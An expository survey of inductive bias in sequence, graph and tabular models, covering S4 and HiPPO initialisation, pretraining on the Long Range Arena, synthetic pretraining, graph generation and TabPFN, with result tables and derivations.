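For each feature, the layer updates its state with a linear recurrence:

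x_k = A x_{k−1} + B u_k,  y_k = C x_k

Here u_k is the input at step k, x_k the state and y_k the output. The matrices A, B and C are the same at every step. Substituting the first equation into itself gives

y_k = CB u_k + CAB u_{k−1} + CA²B u_{k−2} + …

This is a convolution with a filter as long as the sequence. In training, the whole sequence is available, so a program can compute the convolution for all positions at once. In generation, it uses the recurrence and does the same small amount of work for each new element. *Efficiently Modeling Long Sequences with Structured State Spaces* (Gu, Goel and Ré, 2021) introduced a layer called S4 that makes both the convolution and the recurrence fast. The paper's language model generated text about 60 times faster than a transformer of the same size.

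An input from j steps ago is multiplied by A^j on its way to the output, so A determines how fast the influence of past inputs fades. If the state is a single number and A is 0.9, an input keeps 35 per cent of its influence after 10 steps and 0.003 per cent after 100. If A is 0.999, it keeps 90 per cent after 100 steps and 37 per cent after 1,000. The starting value of A matters a great deal, even though training can adjust it. If A starts at 0.9, the influence of an input 1,000 steps back is about 10⁻⁴⁶, so training starts with practically no information about whether that input was useful.

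### Initialisation as a belief about the past

Gu, Dao and colleagues (2020), in *HiPPO*, treated memory as a compression problem. The designer chooses how much weight each past moment deserves, and their method gives the matrices that store the best approximation of the past under that weighting. With a state of one number, the approximation is just an average. Two of their weightings then give these updates:

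- exponentially declining weight: c ← (1 − Δ)c + Δu
- equal weight for the whole history: c ← (1 − 1/k)c + u/k

An exponential moving average gives weight Δ(1 − Δ)^j to the input from j steps ago. A running mean gives equal weight to all k inputs so far. A sliding window gives equal weight to everything inside it and none to anything older. Larger states also record the shape of the past signal, such as whether it was rising or falling.

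S4 starts training with a HiPPO matrix. Gu, Johnson and colleagues later proved in *How to Train Your HiPPO* (2022) that, as S4 uses this matrix, the weight on past inputs declines exponentially and the step size Δ sets how far back the memory reaches, about 1/Δ steps. S4's default values of Δ range from 0.001 to 0.1, which builds in the assumption that useful dependencies span about 10 to 1,000 steps.

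The S4 experiments trained networks with different starting matrices to classify small photographs read one pixel at a time. All of the networks could fit the training images perfectly, but their accuracy on validation images differed by more than 15 percentage points. The starting matrix is therefore an inductive bias. Training can move away from it, so it is a soft bias, like data augmentation.

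A test in the 2022 paper shows how far training can correct a built-in memory that is too short. The network had to reproduce a signal after a delay of 1,000 steps, using a version of S4 with a sliding window of 2/Δ steps. With Δ at 0.002, the window covered exactly 1,000 steps, and the error was 0.058 with A and B fixed and 0.008 with both trained. With Δ at 0.004, the window covered only 500 steps. The error with fixed matrices was then 0.423, hardly better than guessing (0.43), and training them reduced it only to 0.126.

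### The Long Range Arena

*Long Range Arena* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2020) introduced a benchmark of six classification tasks with sequences of about 1,000 to 16,000 elements. In four of them, a network has to work out nested list operations, judge the sentiment of film reviews letter by letter, decide whether two papers are linked by a citation, or classify photographs from a string of pixels. In the other two, it has to decide whether a dashed path connects two points in a picture, also given as a string of pixels. The harder version, Path-X, uses pictures of 16,384 pixels.

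Tay and colleagues excluded pretraining because earlier papers had often confused its benefits with those of the architecture. Leaving it out also meant that the benchmark took little compute to run. A plain transformer averaged 54.4 per cent on the first five tasks, and none of the 11 models they tested learned anything on Path-X.

S4 did far better than earlier models. With the settings from the 2022 paper, it averaged 86.1 per cent over all six tasks and scored 96.4 on Path-X. *Simplified State Space Layers for Sequence Modeling* (Smith, Warrington and Linderman, 2022) raised these figures to 87.4 and 98.5 with a simpler layer. For several years, these results were among the clearest evidence that long sequences need built-in memory. However, some of the built-in knowledge came from the test itself, because Gu and colleagues lowered Δ for Path-X to match the known length of the dependencies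 in that task.

### Pretraining on the task's own data

Amos, Berant and Gupta (2023), in *Never Train from Scratch*, repeated the comparison with one change. Before training each network on the labels, they trained it to predict hidden or upcoming elements of the same training sequences, without adding new data. When they hid elements, they hid half the pixels in most picture tasks and 15 per cent of the letters in text.

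The table gives average accuracy on the six tasks. The larger transformer also uses rotary position codes.

| Network | Labels only | Pretrained on the task data first |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, original size | 53.7% | 81.8% |
| Transformer, larger | 74.3% | 86.2% |
| S4 | 86.1% | 86.8% |

S4's lead over the larger transformer fell from 11.8 points to 0.5. The table also shows that the original benchmark understated how well transformers perform even without pretraining, because a larger network with better position encodings scored 20 points higher.

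Extra computation does not explain the improvement, because Amos and colleagues fixed the total number of passes through the data and used a fifth of them for pretraining. The larger transformer's accuracy still rose from 75.0 to 84.5 per cent on photographs and from 79.1 to 90.2 per cent on film reviews.

A likelier explanation is that the labels contain very little information. The film review task has 25,000 training examples with two possible labels, so the labels supply at most 25,000 bits in total. Pretraining that hides 15 per cent of a 2,000-letter review gives the network 300 letters to predict. A network trained only on labels therefore depends heavily on its inductive bias, while a pretrained network can also learn from the structure of the sequences.

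The same experiment showed that pretraining can replace most of the carefully designed initialisation. In the next table, DLR is a simplified state-space layer in which each number in the state fades independently, and the scores are averages over four of the tasks.

| Layer and starting values | Labels only | Pretrained first |
|---|---|---|
| S4, random | 74.3% | 82.8% |
| S4, designed | 82.9% | 84.5% |
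| DLR, random | 55.0% | 80.5% |
| DLR, designed | 77.3% | 83.4% |

Good starting values raised S4's score by 8.5 points and DLR's by 22.3 without pretraining, but by only 1.7 and 2.9 with it. Pretrained models also learned patterns that a general theory of memory could not supply. On film reviews, S4 learned filters that were more local than the HiPPO filters. On Path-X, its filters had peaks spaced to match the picture's width of 128 pixels, so a pixel could affect the one directly below it.

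Priors learned from the data, like the designed priors that Welling recommends, became more valuable when data were scarce. When Amos and colleagues shrank the training sets of photographs and film reviews, S4's relative gain from pretraining grew to as much as 30 per cent. The networks still had S4's architecture and designed initialisation, so this doesn't show that learned priors are enough on their own for small datasets.

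Some gaps remained after pretraining. In recognising spoken words from 16,000 raw sound samples, the pretrained transformer scored 91.5 per cent and S4 scored 96.5. On a version of Path-X with 65,536 pixels, attention took too much computation to run, while pretraining raised S4's score from 67.8 to 87.1 per cent. Built-in memory also reduced the number of parameters needed. Without pretraining, an S4 network with 100,000 parameters scored 81.4 per cent at classifying photographs, while a transformer with 10 million scored 77.9. Pretraining raised the large transformer's score to 86.5, still below the best S4 score of 89.4.

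The Long Range Arena originally tested models without pretraining, which is an unusual situation for generative models. A generative model trains by predicting or denoising its data, so its ordinary objective already gives it the benefit of pretraining. Early language-modelling results fit this view. Although S4 was far ahead of transformers in the arena, in 2021 it was slightly behind a comparable transformer on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, with a perplexity of 20.95 against 20.51. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better.

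### Priors from random computation

Pretraining can help even when its data doesn't resemble the final task. Amos and colleagues also took Pythia, a small language model pretrained on ordinary text, and trained it on the arena's tasks. It classified photographs from strings of pixels with 67.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 52.6 per cent for the same network started from random weights.

Bloem (2025), in *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, took this further and pretrained transformers on data with no real-world content. The method works as follows:

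1. A program creates an LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, and gives it random weights.
2. It feeds random or previously generated characters into the LSTM and records the characters that come out.
3. It puts the output in a pool, from which later LSTMs, with new random weights, draw their inputs. Some strings therefore pass through many random networks.
4. A transformer trains on strings from the pool, predicting each next character.

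The strings are meaningless but partly predictable. For example, a character that is common at the start of a string tends to be common at the end. Training averages out patterns peculiar to one random network and keeps those that many computations share.

The theory behind this is short. Let p(c) be the probability of drawing program c, and p_c(x) the probability that c produces the string x. The pool then has the distribution m(x) = Σ p(c) p_c(x). A sum of non-negative terms is at least as large as any one of them, so

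−log₂ m(x) ≤ −log₂ p_c(x) + log₂(1/p(c))

The left side is the total loss, in bits, of a model that has learned m perfectly. If the real data come from a program that the generator draws one time in a million, this loss is at most 20 bits more than that of a model that knows the right program, however long the string is. The finite-class bound also adds 20 bits for a class a million times larger. The guarantee doesn't cover data from a program outside the class, and a real transformer only approximates m.

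Bloem's transformers predicted real text and code better than chance without training on either. On both, they also beat simple models that counted which characters followed which in the same passage, and larger transformers did better than smaller ones. They did not beat the counting models on most of the artificial tests, and they failed to solve one as simple as six random bits followed by the same bits in reverse.

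After pretraining on about 20 million synthetic strings, a transformer trained on Wikipedia or the Linux source code converged about a million examples sooner than one starting from random weights, though both reached similar accuracy. Using about twenty synthetic examples to save each real one is inefficient for a single task, but a developer can reuse the pretrained network for many tasks. Researchers have had more success with carefully designed synthetic data for tables.

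This kind of pretraining puts prior knowledge in the data instead of the architecture. A designer still has to choose the generator, and the choice affects what the model learns. Bloem also tried a simulated universal computer as the source, and suggests that the LSTM's inductive bias may suit natural language better. Random transformers are a less natural source because a transformer has to learn the order of a sequence from its position codes. So a transformer can learn the assumption that nearby elements matter by training on a recurrent network's output. Sutton's objection to synthetic data applies more to facts about the world than to general patterns of this kind.

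### What a fixed state cannot recall

Pretraining can teach a network what to remember, but it cannot enlarge a fixed-size state. A state of b bits can distinguish at most 2^b different pasts. A random token from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes about 15.6 bits, so a layer whose state holds 64,000 numbers of 16 bits each could store at most about 66,000 such tokens. Ordinary text is more compressible than random tokens, but names, figures and passwords are not.

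In *Repeat After Me*, Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) proved that a two-layer transformer can copy strings of exponential length, while any model with a fixed-size state eventually fails. Attention makes copying easy because the network can find where the last few tokens occurred before and output the token that came next. In experiments, transformers learned copying more efficiently than fixed-state models and generalised better. Pretrained transformers were also much better than pretrained fixed-state models at copying and retrieving information from their context.

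The sliding-window version of S4 copied a signal from 1,000 steps earlier, a task on which a transformer did no better than guessing. But the delay was always the same, and the state held 1,024 numbers. Answering a question about a long document is harder with a state of fixed size, because the network has to compress the document before it receives the question.

A designer can combine the two kinds of layer. SPADE, a transformer with an added S4 layer, averaged 87.4 per cent on the Long Range Arena without pretraining. MEGA, which puts a simple recurrent average inside its attention blocks, reached 88.2. Both beat S4 and the pretrained transformer, though the networks also differ in other ways.

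Mixing the two kinds of layer also saves memory. In the example with 100,000 elements, four attention layers store 800 million numbers. Replacing three of them with state-space layers leaves about 200 million, and the remaining attention layer can still look up any past element exactly. The saving approaches a factor of four but cannot exceed it, because the attention layer's memory still grows with the sequence.

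### When a full memory misleads

Keeping everything has a different drawback when a model faces problems unlike those in training. Yang and colleagues studied this with arithmetic expressions such as add(square(double(2)), 1), where only the last digit of each result counts. They trained the same six-layer transformer in two ways. One version wrote all its intermediate steps into a single text, which it could read in full. The other, a recursive language model, opened a fresh context for each subproblem. While computing square(4), it could read only that subproblem, and it returned only the answer, 6, to the level above.

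The recursive model needed fewer examples than the ordinary model to become accurate on new expressions like those in training, but the ordinary model caught up. The models differed on calculations longer than any in training. The full text of each training calculation was at most 595 tokens long.

| Length relative to the training limit | Recursive model | Full-text model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
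| 1 to 1.25 | 99.3% | 79.0% |
| 1.25 to 1.5 | 99.3% | 24.5% |
| 2 to 2.5 | 98.6% | 10.6% |
| Over 5 | 76.4% | 9.7% |

With ten possible answers, 10 per cent is about what guessing would give. The task is easier for the recursive model because most subproblems in a long calculation are as short as those in training. Its accuracy dropped at the greatest lengths, where some subproblems were longer than any in the training data.

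To find out what the full-text model had learned, Yang and colleagues planted shortcuts in the training data. In one test, a value returned deep inside the calculation always equalled the final answer during training but not afterwards. The full-text model then got 7.0 per cent of answers right and gave the planted value 92.7 per cent of the time. The recursive model, which could not read that value when it gave its answer, got 87.3 per cent right. Across six such tests, the full-text model followed the shortcut in 70 to 99 per cent of cases.

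The recursive model is built so that changing the text around a subproblem cannot change its answer. A transformer reading the full text can represent the same rule, and Yang and colleagues prove that doing so takes only slightly more machinery. But training favours whichever simple rule fits the examples, and the shortcut may be simpler than this rule. This is an example of the problem Goyal and Bengio describe.

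State-space layers such as S4 and recursive models both limit what information the network can use. S4 discards information mainly by age, while the recursive model discards it according to the structure of the problem. In these experiments, that structure came from training examples that marked where each subproblem began and ended. A program can add these marks to arithmetic problems, but not to most text.

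## Graphs, tables and problems whose dependencies are known

In some problems, unlike in most text, the designer knows exactly which parts depend on which. In a Sudoku, for example, each cell of the 9 × 9 grid must differ from every other cell in its row, column and 3 × 3 block. Built-in structure should do especially well here, since the dependencies it assumes are exactly right and easy to write down.

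### From a dependency graph to an attention mask

*Graphically Structured Diffusion Models* (Weilbach, Harvey and Wood, 2022) uses known dependencies between variables to set the connections in a diffusion model. The designer draws a graph with one node for each variable. Edges join each variable to those it is computed from, and a constraint joins all the variables it involves. A program converts the graph into an attention mask, so that two variables can attend to each other only if an edge or a constraint joins them. The network learns the formulas behind the edges from examples, so the designer does not have to supply them.

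In Sudoku, a cell shares its row with eight other cells and its column with another eight, and its block adds four more. Counting itself, each cell attends to 21 of the 81 cells, so the mask keeps 1,701 of the 6,561 possible links and drops 74 per cent. On a 25 × 25 grid with 5 × 5 blocks, each cell keeps 65 of 625 links, so the mask drops 90 per cent.

The mask still lets any cell affect any other within two layers. Information travels one link per layer, and it can pass through the cell where the row of one crosses the column of the other. Weilbach and colleagues prove that in a connected graph the clean value of each variable may depend on the noisy values of all the others, so the mask has to leave a path between every pair. They therefore let information flow both ways along every edge. In a sorting task, a mask that allowed only one direction did much worse.

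The model was trained on complete Sudoku grids with a random number of cells hidden. It then produced valid grids 98 per cent of the time when given no cells, and 96 per cent of the time when given 16. An ordinary Sudoku program is always right, so the method is more useful where the designer knows the dependencies but has no algorithm for solving the problem.

The mask made a large difference on larger problems. On large grids with a fifth of the cells given, a diffusion model without the mask did no better than random guessing, while the masked model did well. Both models could sort lists of five numbers, but only the masked one could handle longer ones. All the models had equal training time, which favours the masked one partly because its attention takes less computation. The results therefore do not show whether the unmasked model would have caught up if trained for longer. In separate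 tests with limited data, the masked model reached its best performance with fewer than a thousand examples, while the unmasked one needed many more.

On the ordinary 9 × 9 grid, the unmasked network learned part of the structure by itself, concentrating some of its attention on the rows, columns and blocks that the mask would have imposed. A generic network can evidently discover the dependencies of a small puzzle, but this gets harder as the puzzle grows.

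Some of the benefit came from including intermediate values in the training data. Suppose a circuit has 1,024 inputs and 1,023 gates, each either AND or OR. If the data include only the final output, each example supplies at most one bit, so identifying the gates takes at least 1,023 examples. If the data also include every gate's output, a few examples may be enough. In Weilbach and colleagues' tests, training time rose exponentially with the number of layers of gates when the intermediate values were left out, but much more slowly when the model had both the values and the mask.

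Weilbach and colleagues also trained the masked model to split a matrix into the product of two others, one of which contained only zeros and ones. The training matrices had at most ten rows and columns, but the model still worked on some with up to 200. The dependency graph did not have to be perfect. Leaving out the constraint that a sorted list is in order hardly mattered, but replacing the graph with random links made the results much worse.

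### Writing a graph as a sequence

When a model generates a graph, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule without their positions in space, the designer doesn't know the edges in advance but does know that the numbering of the nodes is arbitrary. DiGress, a diffusion model from 2022, has this symmetry built in. It starts from random node and edge types and corrects them step by step, using a network that is equivariant to reordering the nodes, so every numbering of the same graph is equally likely.

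DiGress has to process every pair of nodes at every step. A graph with 1,750 nodes has about 1.5 million pairs, and *Scaling Novel Graph Generation via Lightweight Structure-Guided Autoregressive Models* (2026) reports that DiGress ran out of memory at that size on a graphics processor with 95 gigabytes available. In *Graph Generative Pre-trained Transformer*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead write each graph as a list of nodes followed by a list of edges, and train a standard transformer on these lists. They argue that what such a model can learn from large datasets outweighs the loss of the symmetry.

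AutoGraph, which Chen, Krimmel and Borgwardt (2025), in *Flatten Graphs as Sequences*, introduced, writes a graph as a random walk:

1. Start at a random node and number it 1.
2. Move to a random neighbour not yet visited and give it the next number. In brackets, list any earlier nodes it is joined to, apart from the one the walk just left.
3. If there is no unvisited neighbour, write a break and continue from a random unvisited node.

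If nodes A, B and C form a triangle and D is attached to C, the walk A, B, C, D gives "1, 2, 3 (1), 4". Starting at C and visiting A, B and then D gives "1, 2, 3 (1), break, 4 (1)". Both sequences describe the same graph, but the transformer has to learn that from examples. Training on many random walks acts as data augmentation.

The bracketed lists build structure into the input format. Without them, an edge appears only when the walk follows it, which may be long after both its nodes have appeared. In a test on planar graphs, which can be drawn with no edges crossing, a model trained on walks without the lists produced almost no valid new graphs.

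The table compares results on two collections of drug-like molecules, MOSES and GuacaMol. Fréchet ChemNet distance (FCD) is the molecular counterpart of the FID score for images, so lower is better. The last two rows come from *Beyond Flat Walks* (Bian, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which trained a small transformer with about 11 million parameters on AutoGraph's sequences and on sequences that also describe groups of nodes.

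| Generator | MOSES: valid | MOSES: new | MOSES: FCD | GuacaMol: valid | GuacaMol: new | GuacaMol: FCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiGress, symmetry built in | 85.7% | 95.0% | 1.19 | 85.2% | 99.9% | 1.93 |
| AutoGraph | 87.4% | 85.9% | 0.91 | 91.6% | 97.7% | 1.17 |
| Small transformer, AutoGraph's sequences | 97.7% | 99.0% | 0.70 | 96.7% | 99.8% | 1.80 |
| Small transformer, grouped sequences | 98.5% | 97.1% | 0.26 | 96.6% | 99.6% | 0.99 |

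AutoGraph's molecules are more often valid than DiGress's and resemble real ones more closely, but on MOSES more of them are copies from the training data. Multiplying the rates of validity and novelty gives the share of molecules that are both valid and new. On MOSES this is 81 per cent for DiGress and 75 per cent for AutoGraph, while on GuacaMol it is 85 per cent for DiGress and 89 per cent for AutoGraph. The small transformer does better than DiGress on both collections by this measure. These models differ in size, training data and training methods, so the comparison shows that a generator can do without built-in symmetry, but not that the symmetry is harmful.

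AutoGraph's speed is a clearer advantage. It generated a graph made of densely connected communities in 0.14 seconds, while DiGress took 13 seconds on the same kind of chip. AutoGraph also needed less than a third of the training time to reach the same standard, although its network is larger than those of earlier graph generators. After full training, 92.5 per cent of its graphs were valid, distinct and new, compared with 60 per cent for DiGress.

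Bian and colleagues tested built-in structure more closely by keeping the transformer the same and changing only how it reads and writes graphs. A clustering program divides each graph into communities, and the sequence marks where each community begins and ends. These sequences are about twice as long as plain walks through the graph, so the models trained on plain walks made more passes over the data to keep training time comparable. On all five collections of molecules, grouping brought the generated molecules closer to the real ones. It also made the model copy more training molecules, though randomising the order of the communities reduced the copying.

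Grouping helped only when the communities matched the data. On one set of artificial graphs, the clustering program split the true communities into pieces much too small, and 28 per cent of the generated graphs were valid, distinct and new, compared with 67 per cent for plain walks. On graphs with two levels of communities, one version of the model scored 8 per cent with the program's communities and 74 per cent with the true ones.

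Prior knowledge can also come from other training data, as it did for long sequences. Chen, Krimmel and Borgwardt first trained AutoGraph on a large collection of artificial graphs, which raised its score on the community graphs from 92.5 to 97.5 per cent.

### Learning about tables from invented tables

Tables have less obvious structure than molecules or images. The order of the rows usually carries no information, and any column may depend on any other. For decades, the standard method for predicting one column from the rest was gradient-boosted trees, which add together the outputs of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it.

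TabPFN is a transformer for the same task. It is mainly a predictor, but like a generative model it learns a probability distribution, in this case over the missing values of a column. The latest version in Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) learned only from artificial tables. A program makes each one as follows:

1. It draws a random number of rows and columns.
2. It draws a random graph of causes and effects with no loops.
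3. For each row, it fills the variables without causes with random values, then computes every other variable from its causes, using randomly chosen functions and noise.
4. It picks some variables as the visible columns and one as the target.

The transformer receives the whole table with the target missing in some rows and predicts the missing values. After training on more than 8 trillion tokens of such data, it can do the same for a real table, using the filled-in rows as examples without changing its weights.

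If D stands for the filled-in rows and c for a possible causal model, the prediction with the lowest expected loss is

p(y | x, D) = Σ_c p(c | D) p(y | x, c)

The Bayesian prediction averages the predictions of all causal models, weighted by how probable each one is given the table. Suppose only two models are possible, they are equally likely beforehand, and the filled-in rows are nine times as probable under the first. The weights are then 0.9 and 0.1. If the first model gives a patient an 80 per cent chance of recovery and the second gives 30 per cent, the prediction is 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 30 = 75 per cent. TabPFN never computes this sum explicitly, but training moves its predictions towards the same answer.

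Most of TabPFN's prior knowledge is therefore in the program that generates the tables. The network also contains some structure, with separate stages that process each column, combine the cells of a row and compare rows. But many of the improvements in the latest version are changes to the program. For example, Prior Labs found that the previous version handled rapid oscillations poorly and added better oscillating functions. It also added tables with map coordinates, tables that change over time, and tasks where the test rows lie outside the range of the training rows. This fits Brooks's view that human effort moves elsewhere. It also partly supports Sutton's warning about synthetic data, because the developers had to notice what the generated tables lacked and add it by hand.

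The approach has worked well on increasingly large tables. The first TabPFN handled a thousand rows. The second version handled up to 10,000 and was the first model of its kind to beat tuned tree methods on standard benchmarks. According to Prior Labs, TabPFN-3 won more than 80 per cent of its comparisons with tuned combinations of the leading tree methods on TabArena, a public benchmark of 51 datasets with up to 100,000 rows. It also beat tree methods that had been tuned for eight hours on 13 larger datasets, which had up to a million rows and 200 columns. Prior Labs chose these larger datasets itself, but TabPFN-3 also ranked first on 14 large datasets from a public collection.

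Rezaee reports more mixed results across 142 datasets. Models like TabPFN were strongest on small and medium tables whose test rows came from the same distribution as the training rows. Tree-based and other deep-learning methods were competitive or better when the test rows came from a later period or from different groups. TabPFN-3 beat the tree methods on four large datasets with later test rows, which suggests this weakness is shrinking, but four datasets are too few to confirm it.

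An earlier paper, *TabPFN-2.5* (2025), reports that on tables with up to 10,000 rows, tree ensembles trained to imitate TabPFN on a particular dataset beat ordinary tree methods. Since the imitators are also made of trees, the form of the model cannot account for all of TabPFN's advantage. Much of it probably comes from what TabPFN learned from the invented tables.

### The structure gap

A designer who puts known structure into the data still gives it to the model. Patel and Soltanalian (2026), in *The Structure Gap*, instead consider a learner that receives only ordinary examples. They argue that known structure is information, and that a learner without it needs extra data or computation to recover it. In many problems, more data brings such a learner closer to a method that uses the structure, but no finite amount closes the gap.

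They prove this exactly for a simple case, recovering a signal from m noisy measurements. A solver that knows how the measurements arise from the signal makes the smallest possible error on average. A learner that fits a linear rule to N examples has an expected error larger by a factor of

1 + m/(N − m − 1)

This factor never reaches one, but with 32 measurements the learner's error is only 10 per cent larger after 353 examples and 1 per cent larger after 3,233. The gap soon becomes too small to matter in most uses.

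Another theorem concerns regions that the data never cover. Divide the possible inputs into M equally likely regions, each with its own label of 0 or 1. A learner can only guess in a region it has not seen, so for the hardest set of labels its expected error is at least

½(1 − 1/M)^N

With a million regions and a million examples, the error is at least 18 per cent. The proof assumes that knowing the label of one region does not help predict the label of another. That is false when a compact law governs all the regions, which is the case where Patel and Soltanalian recommend building in structure. A learner that finds the law does not need examples from every region. The bound based on description length then depends on the length of the law instead of the number of regions, although ordinary training may not find the law.

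Patel and Soltanalian also prove that two functions with the same symmetry can agree on all the training data and still disagree on an input that the symmetry does not relate to any training example. An equivariant network therefore has an advantage over an unconstrained one only on transformed versions of its training examples.

In their most relevant experiment, they trained networks to decide whether a path connects two nodes of a graph. They used 16,384 graphs with eight nodes for training and larger ones for testing. Guessing would be right half the time.

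| Method | 8 nodes | 24 nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network | 97.8% | 73.1% |
| Message passing, four layers | 100.0% | 95.5% |
| Breadth-first search | 100% | 100% |

Breadth-first search is a standard algorithm that explores outwards from the starting node, so it needs no training. On larger graphs, the message-passing network loses about a fifth as much accuracy as the fully connected network. These results are evidence for built-in architecture as well as for outside solvers. Patel and Soltanalian count convolutions, message passing and equivariant layers as uses of structure. Their two other main experiments, on recovering signals, compare learners only with solvers.

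The fully connected network is a weak baseline, however. It has a separate input for each of the 24 × 24 = 576 possible pairs of nodes, and all but 64 of these inputs were always zero in training. The weights attached to the other 512 received no training signal, so poor results on larger graphs were predictable. A transformer uses the same weights for every element and would not have this fault. It might still fail on larger graphs, as the full-text transformer of Yang and colleagues did on longer calculations, but Patel and Soltanalian did not test one. They also count any network that closes the gap by encoding structure as support for their claim. The experiment is therefore good evidence against ignoring structure altogether, but it does little to show how much structure a modern generic model needs built in.

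### Replacing specialised models

Rezaee's review *The Illusion of Replacement* (August 2026) mainly criticises language models that read structured data as text, so it is less a defence of built-in architecture than its title suggests. In one experiment it discusses, researchers changed only how they described a graph in words, and the language model's accuracy changed by 5 to 62 percentage points, depending on the task. Supplying the graph through a learned encoder instead of a description raised accuracy by up to 73 points on related tests.

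Similarly, the language models in three well-known forecasting systems evidently contributed little. When researchers removed them, the remaining networks did as well or better in most comparisons and took up to a thousand times less time to train and run. Shuffling the input sequence barely changed the original systems' predictions, even though order is central to forecasting.

Rezaee considers TabPFN, which reads tables directly, one of the strongest rivals to language models on tabular data, and attributes its inductive bias mainly to pre-training rather than to a specialised architecture. The review also cites the success of a transformer that learned from the text notation of 1.1 billion molecules and outperformed graph networks on several tasks, though smaller models of this kind had trouble with rings and branches.

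Rezaee finds language models most promising for choosing and combining other tools. One system that selects and refines prediction models earned medals in 64 per cent of the data-science competitions researchers tested it on. This supports using outside tools, which need not have structure built into their architecture. But the review also cites some direct evidence for building structure into the architecture. In one comparison, a network with built-in symmetry under reordering matched a transformer at learning from examples in its input, with about a tenth as many parameters.
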